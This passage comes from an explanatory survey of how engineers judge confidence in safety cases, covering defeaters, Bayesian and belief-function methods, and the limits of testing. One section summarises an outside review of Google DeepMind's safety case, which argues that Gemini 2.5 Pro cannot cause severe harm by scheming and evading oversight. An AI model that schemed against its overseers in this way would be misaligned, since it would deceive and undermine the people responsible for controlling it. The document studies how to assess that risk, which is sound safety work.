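- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. When a program that checks code cannot decide whether something is an error, a person has to decide, and may be wrong. Ten such decisions might be acceptable but a hundred might not.
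- Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible doubts are so trivial that even a large number of them stays below it. Warnings about programming style may be an example.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain when the engineers finish. The classes improve on the York stopping rule in one respect, because engineers must add small doubts together as well as judge each one. But engineers must still estimate risks they do not fully understand, as in the York method, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not tell them where to set the threshold.

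A decision to accept a doubt can also go out of date, and the people who made it may have left by then. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, mainly on safety cases but also on related documentation, and listed 16 things the record should contain, grouped under six questions: who, what, when, where, why and how.

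One of their examples is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The card would record who raised this doubt, their expertise, how they found it, and which version of the drone they were considering. It would also state which part of the drone the doubt applies to and under what conditions, why it matters, and how severe the consequences could be. Under "how", the engineers describe their response, its limits, the remaining risk, and what should make them revisit the doubt. Gohar and colleagues want the card to preserve rejected arguments too, since these show a reviewer how hard the engineers searched.

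The instruction about when to look again is especially useful because it turns an accepted doubt into a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that requires the organisation to act. A card would also have been more informative than the label "Open" that BAE Systems gave to the fatal hazard on the Nimrod. There is little evidence so far that the cards work. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two example systems themselves and leave studies with other users to future work.

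### Doubts that nobody has thought of

Goodenough and colleagues accept that engineers will never identify every defeater, partly because people may use a system in ways nobody imagined. In their approach, engineers stop looking when further doubts no longer seem credible, and the list of doubts lets others see where they stopped.

Bloomfield and Rushby appear to ask for more, but "indefeasible" can have two meanings. In the strict sense, it means that no information, known or unknown, would overturn the conclusion. Nobody could check this without already having the unknown information. In the weaker sense, it means that the engineers are confident no such information exists. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the weaker sense, since they write that fallible people cannot know that a safety argument's premises are true and can only try to establish indefeasible belief in them.

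They justify this confidence by the quality of the search. Engineers build the argument from only five kinds of step, which rules out many common errors. Where possible, they reuse standard sub-arguments that specialists have already examined. They check whether the evidence supports the claim more than its opposite, and both developers and outside assessors look for defeaters. If such a search finds no serious doubt, that is some evidence that none exists.

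The strength of that evidence depends on whether the search would have found a serious doubt had one existed. If someone had asked Boeing's engineers about old, badly bonded metal in salty air, they might have replied that it could not credibly cause a larger tear than a broken engine blade would. The standard requires engineers to answer only credible doubts, and they judge credibility by the same beliefs that may be mistaken. They can therefore meet the standard in good faith and still be wrong, most easily about the kind of accident that Downer calls epistemic.

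One way to test a search is to have two teams examine the same safety case separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 serious doubts, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so it probably found about half of all the doubts, which suggests a total of around 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five probably remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same training and overlook the same things, so the teams should come from different fields.

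The weaker sense of indefeasible confidence is still a useful standard. It focuses attention on doubts that could change a decision, whereas a simple count gives a corrupted file the same weight as a missing hazard. But it describes the search for doubts, not the system itself. Anyone who claims it in a safety case should record who searched, for how long and for what. An engineer who later finds a new doubt that could change the decision has reason to reopen it, even if nobody has been harmed.

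### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the AI model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to look for doubts about this argument.

The safety case has two branches. The first is the claim that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) to cause severe harm in this way. The second is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests designed to measure them.

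Six reviewers each worked on the case for about one day a week over three months, or about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Together they then checked its scope and logic, made their own model of the system, and worked out four ways the AI model could contribute to severe harm. They weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples and wrote three counter-cases.

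Many of the reviewers' concerns were about missing definitions. The safety case does not define "severe harm", and Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it. The case covers "internal deployment" but does not specify whether this means a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also does not specify what would make it invalid, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks.

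These omissions matter because the missing details determine what would count as a defeater. A reviewer cannot show that a system may cause severe harm without knowing how much harm is severe, and a test of the model alone provides less evidence about a model with tools.

The most important criticism concerns the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind supports it with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The safety case describes its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, which says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They offer two counter-examples:

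- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

According to the reviewers, what mattered in both cases was that someone could change an important system and that the ordinary controls failed. Nobody needed stealth in either case.

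The CrowdStrike failure is a good rebuttal of the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital failure is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents at other companies, so Google DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm and that its own oversight is better. It would then have to reword the premise and provide evidence for the new version, which is what a defeater is meant to prompt. The examples show that the premise lacks support, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

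If severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, showing that the model lacks stealth no longer helps, and the whole case depends on its lack of situational awareness. For both abilities, the reviewers found that the tests moderately supported what they measured, that the model did not reliably show the ability on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the conclusion that it would lack the ability in use. The reviewers expressed these judgements in words because they found numerical estimates too subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

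Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters but judged that its case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks from these defeaters or explain why those risks were acceptable, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the defeaters are unresolved rather than accepted as residual doubts.

According to the three counter-cases, Google DeepMind relied too much on tests of behaviour, on human oversight, and on evidence about the finished model rather than about how the company developed and managed it. Some of the other complaints are only about form. For example, the reviewers' notation does not allow an "either this or that" step in the main argument, but such a step can be logically valid.

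The review shows that a few outsiders, some new to safety cases, can find serious weaknesses in a published argument with little help from its authors. It does not show that the model was unsafe. Nor does it show how Google DeepMind decided to deploy the model, because the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was used in that decision or was only a research exercise. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of the analyses they found missing may exist but be unpublished. They praised the company for publishing the case and considered its gaps typical of the field.

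The review is also not a fair test of Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield, who helped invent the method, co-wrote the review, and no other team reviewed the same safety case without the method for comparison. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which counters the developer's bias but may introduce the opposite one. An unfavourable verdict was likely in any case, because Assurance 2.0 requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in their earlier report that it may be impossible to assure AI systems after they are built, since they lack the kind of design that gives engineers reasons to think them safe. The findings, such as the undefined terms and the unsupported premise, are therefore more informative than the verdict.

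Four person-months of work covered only one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further. They leave open how many rounds a proper review would need, and whether it could be fast enough for companies under pressure to release their models.

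## Third view: express the doubt as a probability

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case described their confidence in words because they found numbers too subjective. Researchers at City, University of London, among them Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, have long argued for numbers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) hold that doubt about a safety claim is itself a kind of uncertainty, and that probability lets engineers combine doubts from different sources in one calculation. Anyone deciding whether to run a system also needs to know how much risk the doubt adds, and they can't work that out from a phrase like "moderate confidence".

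Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some practitioners they respect oppose such numbers as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. These critics often want better engineering practices instead. But to show that one set of practices is better than another, they would have to argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities.

### A claim and the confidence in it

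A nuclear reactor's protection system rarely has to act. Engineers call each occasion when it must act a demand, and the chance that it fails on the next one is its probability of failure on demand. An engineer might claim that this probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The engineer's confidence is the probability that this claim about the system's behavior is true, given what people know about the system.

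*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that survives 4,602 test demands without failing. This supports 99% confidence that the software fails at most once in 1,000 demands. By the same calculation, it supports only about 37% confidence that the software fails at most once in 10,000. A claimed failure rate therefore means little without a stated confidence. Both percentages assume that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure, and doubt about either assumption lowers them.

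The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows the problem with leaving confidence unstated. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. The engineers re-examined the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the new figure, and later tests supported it. But according to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be. At one stage people seemed to reason that, since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues investigated whether such reasoning is ever justified.

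### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few experts can state a complete prior. An expert may be able to state only 80% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 100,000. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the worst answer.

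Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, work through this 80% example. If the claim is true, the worst possibility is a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. If it is false, the expert has not said how bad the system might be, so the worst possibility is that it fails every time. Before the system has operated at all, the expected probability of failure is therefore

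0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.200008,

or about 1 in 5. Almost all of this comes from the 20% doubt.

Bishop and colleagues concede that such a result is too pessimistic to be useful. It also rules out the shortcut at Sizewell B, at least before any operation. An expert would need 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper limit.

The worst case improves quickly once the system operates without accidents. A system that always fails would have failed on its first demand, so the assessor has to find a new worst case that is compatible with the record. Suppose the system has completed 1,000 demands safely. The table shows three failure probabilities it might have if the claim is false.

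| Failure probability if the claim is false | Chance of 1,000 safe demands | Remaining doubt about the claim | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.001% | About 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 900 | 33% | 7.7% | About 1 in 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 18.6% | About 1 in 37,000 |

A very bad system would almost certainly have had an accident by now, so the safe record nearly eliminates that possibility. A slightly bad system could easily have survived, but it adds little risk. The worst case lies between them, at about 1 in 900. Such a system has a 33% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, while a system that meets the claim has a 99% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the original 20% and 80% by these chances, giving 0.066 and 0.792, so the doubt falls to 0.066 out of 0.858, or 7.7%. The expected probability of failure is then

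0.9233 × 0.00001 + 0.0767 × 0.00111 ≈ 0.0000944,

which is just under 1 in 10,000. The exact calculation reaches this limit after about 940 demands, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the figure as 1,000.

The number of safe demands required depends heavily on the expert's confidence. With 99% confidence instead of 80%, about 40 would be enough, and with 60% it would take about 2,200. A more ambitious claim helps much less. If the expert were 80% confident of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, the system would still need about 850 safe demands. Engineers who want to show that early operation is safe should therefore work on making a modest claim more certain.

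This matters for aircraft, where regulators ask for extremely low failure rates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini imagine an assessor who is 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 1 in a billion per flight, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The expected risk on an early flight could then be about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. They note that industry already takes sensible precautions, such as introducing new systems in small numbers and monitoring them, but that official risk figures usually leave out the doubt that makes these precautions necessary.

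However long the system in the example runs safely, its worst-case failure probability never falls below 1 in 100,000, because the calculation places all the favourable belief exactly at that value. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this limit unreasonable. They suggest that an expert might also give some probability, however small, that the system contains no faults. A long enough safe record then makes that possibility almost certain, and the expected probability of failure approaches zero. The assumption that a system might be free of faults is easier to defend for a simple program that engineers have checked mathematically than for a complex one.

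Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a belief can be conservative for one question and not for another. Suppose that, after 1,000 safe demands, someone wants to know the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. Repeating the single-demand limit 1,000 times gives about 9%. The correct worst case is about 6.5%, which arises when the bad system fails about once in 1,300 demands. Salako and Muhammad also show that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the expert specifies the prior in more detail. An expert who finds the method too pessimistic can therefore supply more information, if there is evidence for it.

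A more serious weakness is the assumption that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The count of safe demands must also be accurate, and it would not have been for the insulin pumps that kept no record of excess doses.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

For a catastrophe that could happen only once, nobody can wait for 1,000 safe demands, and people have to rely on a scientific argument that it is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of the catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

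P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The second term is then 1 in ten million and the first is negligible, so the total risk is about a hundred times the stated figure. In Ord and colleagues' example, the risk under a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000, which raises the total to just over 1 in a million.

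The correction matters only for very small stated risks. If a report had put the risk at 10%, a possible flaw of this size would hardly change that estimate. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but serious errors occur there too. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their model. Ord and colleagues distinguish such model failures from errors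 in the underlying theory and errors in calculation, and recommend estimating the chance of each.

They apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential study put the risk of a catastrophe from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Part of the argument relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears.

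Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit. The discovery of the flaw supports Ord and colleagues' warning that safety arguments contain unnoticed flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The most important number in the formula is therefore the risk if the argument is flawed, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

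For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of destroying the Earth if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could answer that an error in a safety report gives no particular reason to expect the end of the world, and that the chance is far below 0.15%. The formula shows that the two sides disagree about the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, but it cannot settle what that chance is.

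It also suggests reducing the risk by adding a second, independent argument, because both are less likely to fail than one. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument is that such black holes would evaporate. Its second is that, if they did not, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars. The benefit shrinks if both arguments rest on the same mistaken theory.

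### Belief functions and subjective logic

A single probability can hide how little anyone knows. An assessor might give a claim a 50% chance of being true because half of many tests went badly, or because nobody has run any. Belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, let the assessor leave some belief unassigned to either the claim or its negation. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, builds on this idea. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to one: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence.

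An assessor can calculate these numbers from observations. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, a common version sets belief at *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief at *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty at 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Without any observations, uncertainty is 1. After four of each kind, belief and disbelief are both 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.2. After 49 of each, they are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. With a base rate of one half, the claim has a 50% probability in all three cases, but the uncertainty value shows how much evidence that probability is based on.

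In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) carry such opinions from the evidence up to the main claim of a safety argument, and give each inference its own opinion. In their example, every inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even when the assessors fully trust all the evidence, belief in the main claim reaches only 0.86. With less perfect evidence, it is 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules assume the evidence is independent, which is often false, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. The numbers would then be too high, because one flaw in the dataset could affect all of those measurements.

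Confidence can also change while a system is running. Herd and Heinemann (2026) try this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, using software that helps a car recognise traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before operation, the software detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones. In a driving simulator, a monitor then examines ten camera frames at a time and records a violation whenever the software misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Belief in the software's performance rises slowly while no violations occur and drops at once when one does.

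Herd and Heinemann deliberately avoid a Bayesian update here because they consider a lack of violations weak evidence of safety but want a violation to prompt immediate action. They suggest, for instance, that an operator could call for more human supervision when disbelief passes a set level. The result no longer has the plain meaning of a Bayesian probability, so it is better suited to raising an alarm than to estimating the chance of an accident.

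The experiment was also easier than real driving because the simulator provided the position of every cone. On a road, the monitor would need another way to detect that the software had missed one. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although a cone hidden behind another vehicle may stay hidden from one group to the next. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem to future work.

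### Graydon and Holloway's review

Researchers often support a numerical method by showing that it gives a plausible answer for one example. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA memorandum, tested twelve proposed techniques more severely. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent an argument as a web of linked probabilities, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each published example and then changed it to see whether the technique would give an implausible result. Nine of the twelve techniques did. Two of the others had no example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to such changes.

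One of the nine techniques uses belief functions to rate how far the evidence for a safety argument is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument with 21 hazards. They rated the evidence for 19 hazards as good (0.80 sufficient and 0.10 insufficient each), the evidence for another as somewhat weaker, and the evidence for the last as 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient. The technique still gave the whole argument an acceptable rating of 0.765 sufficient and only 0.096 uncertain. The argument had scored 0.801 with good evidence for every hazard, so the poor evidence for one hazard lowered the score by less than 0.04, even though that hazard alone might kill someone.

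Graydon and Holloway then described the 19 well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the argument's sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and its uncertainty rose to 0.868, which made the argument unacceptable. Engineers can often choose whether to describe a danger as one hazard or several, so they could reverse the result without changing how safe the system is.

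Another technique failed when the completeness of the hazard list was in doubt. When Graydon and Holloway entered 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the technique gave 90% confidence that the system was safe. When they entered 0.1%, it still gave 86%.

They also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. The developers of one compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to adjust the technique and to test it. The developers of another asked 21 safety experts about it, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their opinion is weak evidence that it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that numerical techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for deciding whether to use a critical system.

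Graydon and Holloway did not conclude that probability theory is wrong, nor did they show that unaided judgement does better. A technique can fail on extreme examples and still be more accurate on average than an expert's impression, but its supporters would have to show this. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different sound arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

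### What practitioners think of the numbers

The interviews by Diemert and colleagues suggest that these techniques have had little effect on practice. All 19 practitioners had used review and 12 had used defeaters, but only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Some critics worried that people would trust a number merely because it looked scientific, and said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One imagined telling a regulator that there was 86% confidence that a system would not hurt anyone, then having to explain where the figure came from. Others doubted that engineers could turn their knowledge into numbers at all. The methods can also take a lot of work, because some need several numbers for every part of an argument, and a real safety case may have about 500 parts. Even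 then, it may be unclear whether a result of 0.82 is high enough to put the system into service, or whether the engineers should try for 0.87.

The practitioner with the positive opinion had used Bayesian networks and found that experts gave more useful answers when they could react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, than when they had to produce their own. But the starting figure could also make the answers less reliable, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

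The interviews show that practitioners distrust the methods, but they are not evidence that the methods give wrong answers. At least 12 of the 13 critics had never used one of these methods on a real system. The practitioners were also dissatisfied with the alternatives. Nine doubted the results of confidence assessments in general, and some of them complained that engineers have no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

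### The defenders' reply

Supporters of using probabilities answer that people who decide whether to run a dangerous system cannot avoid judging how likely it is to fail. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risks, makes this point about both AI and the space shuttle *Challenger*. The available probabilities are often rough and disputed, but when doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have nothing better to work with. If they refuse to write down a number, they still make the judgement, but it is harder to check. Littlewood and Strigini add that a calculation may show that engineers have little reason for confidence in a new system. They regard this as an advantage, because the alternative is to run the system without knowing how weak the evidence is.

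This is a good reason to estimate the doubt, but not to trust a particular method of calculating it. Bloomfield and Rushby, defending Assurance 2.0, answer Graydon and Holloway more specifically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that they apply numbers only after engineers have judged the argument valid and sound, and that they choose conservative methods of calculation. In the example with 21 hazards, the bad evidence for one hazard would have stopped the assessment before anyone calculated a total, so good evidence for the others could not have hidden it.

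The answer is weaker against the other half of the example, where the verdict depended on how engineers divided the hazards. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), multiplies together the confidence levels for all the claims that rest directly on evidence. If engineers give each claim 95% confidence, two claims yield 90% and twenty yield 36%. Careful engineers would be more confident in each of twenty narrow claims than in each of two broad ones, but the calculation does not require this.

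Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem because it does not require dividing the argument into parts. It was not among the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway tested. An expert gives one claim and one level of confidence in it, and the method's assumptions are easy to state. It can also help with practical decisions, such as how many aircraft to fly in the first year, but whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 justifies a halt also depends on the consequences of an accident and of a halt.

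The weak point is the expert's confidence, because the method offers no way to check whether 80% is right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims in their industry have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such data, even for properties that engineers had supposedly proved. With good data, an assessor could defend 80% against a colleague who thought 60% more realistic. In the example, that disagreement makes the difference between about 940 safe demands and 2,200.

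## Can testing show that no fault remains?

Almost every safety case relies on tests, but even a long run without failures does not normally prove that a system has no faults left. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". This rule has one exception, which rarely applies to real software. Tests without failures are still evidence, and statistical methods can be used to estimate how strong that evidence is.

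### Trying every input

Testers can show that a program has no faults by running it on every possible input, if there are few enough inputs and a trustworthy way to check each answer. A program that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second could try them all in about four seconds. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* mentions this exception and adds that tests also rule out bugs for the particular inputs tested. Both conclusions require the program to behave the same way each time it receives the same input. If its answer also depends on the clock or on data stored during earlier runs, it may pass a test and later fail the same one.

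Dijkstra's own example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 million billion, and testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Today, a computer running a billion tests a second could cover every pair in about seven months. But a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at the same speed would take some 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

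Dijkstra's circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life. Every possible multiplication still had to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones users would ask for. A sample of tests could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a program's correctness by treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Programmers also have to look at its structure.

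### Why no tool can check every program

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it is correct. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose someone claims to have a tool that always determines whether a program correctly doubles a number. A programmer could then write a program that first runs the tool on the program's own text. If the tool outputs "correct", the program returns a wrong answer. If the tool outputs "incorrect", the program doubles the number properly. The tool is wrong in both cases, so the claim is false.

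Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A tool can still be right about many programs if it sometimes answers "don't know" or raises a false alarm, and engineers can prove that a particular program meets its specification. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, but this is exhaustive testing again with even more cases.

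### What tests without failures do show

If testers cannot try every input, they can try a sample and estimate how often the program fails. Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and either contains a fault or does not, because users supply different inputs and only some of them trigger the fault. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the chance comes from the inputs.

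Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* passes, statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

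*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests with no failures, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 series of *n* tests would be free of failures. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*, so supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands takes 4,602 test demands without a failure.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw during a trial. If none of 1,500 patients had a reaction, it might still affect up to 1 patient in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unseen side effects look more common than they are, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

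Ten thousand passes are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If people use the program a million times a day, it could fail 300 times a day. Reducing the limit to one failure a day would take three million passes.

The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- The test inputs resemble those of real use and occur in similar proportions.
- The tests are independent. Ten thousand near-copies of one test are worth little more than that one test.
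- The system stays the same. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, explain that when testers of highly critical software find a fault, they have to repair it and start counting again from zero, because nobody can be sure that the repair works.
- The testers notice every failure.

The last assumption gets harder to meet as the number of tests grows. A person can check a few hundred answers, but a million tests need an automatic check, and Bertolino and Strigini point out that such a check usually covers only some of the conditions for a right answer. It might confirm that a program returned a number within a plausible range, but not that the number was right. If the check catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

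After a long series of successful tests, testers may wonder whether the program is good or the tests are weak. One response is to make programs more "testable", so that any fault is likely to show up in tests. Bertolino and Strigini warn that this can make a program less reliable, because a fault that shows up easily in tests also shows up easily in use. Suppose two programs each have a 50% chance of containing a fault, and both pass 5,000 tests. In the first, a fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 runs, so the tests would almost certainly have revealed it, and the chance that one remains is only 0.7%. In the second, a fault would cause a failure once in a million runs, so the tests would almost certainly have missed it, and the chance that one remains is still about 50%. The first program is much less likely to contain a fault, yet it is about 13 times as likely to fail on its next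 run, because a fault in it would cause failures 1,000 times as often.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked how long it would take to test software on which lives depend. Designers of such systems often aim for a probability of failure of about 1 in a billion for a flight or mission of several hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

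Butler and Finelli considered a target failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. The table shows how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure.

| Copies under test at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
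| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the system met the target, testers would need three times as long under the 3/*n* rule, even if they saw no failures. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Testing seems more promising if engineers repair each fault as it appears and then predict the reliability of the improved program. Statisticians have developed reliability growth models to make this prediction. Butler and Finelli applied one to results from an earlier experiment with six programs. One of these programs failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the curve they fitted to the data, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level.

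For a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. If the curve continued, engineers would reach the target by removing 23 bugs. But they can't repair a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd would do so so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the curve, which the experimenters had observed only at high failure rates, also holds at very low ones.

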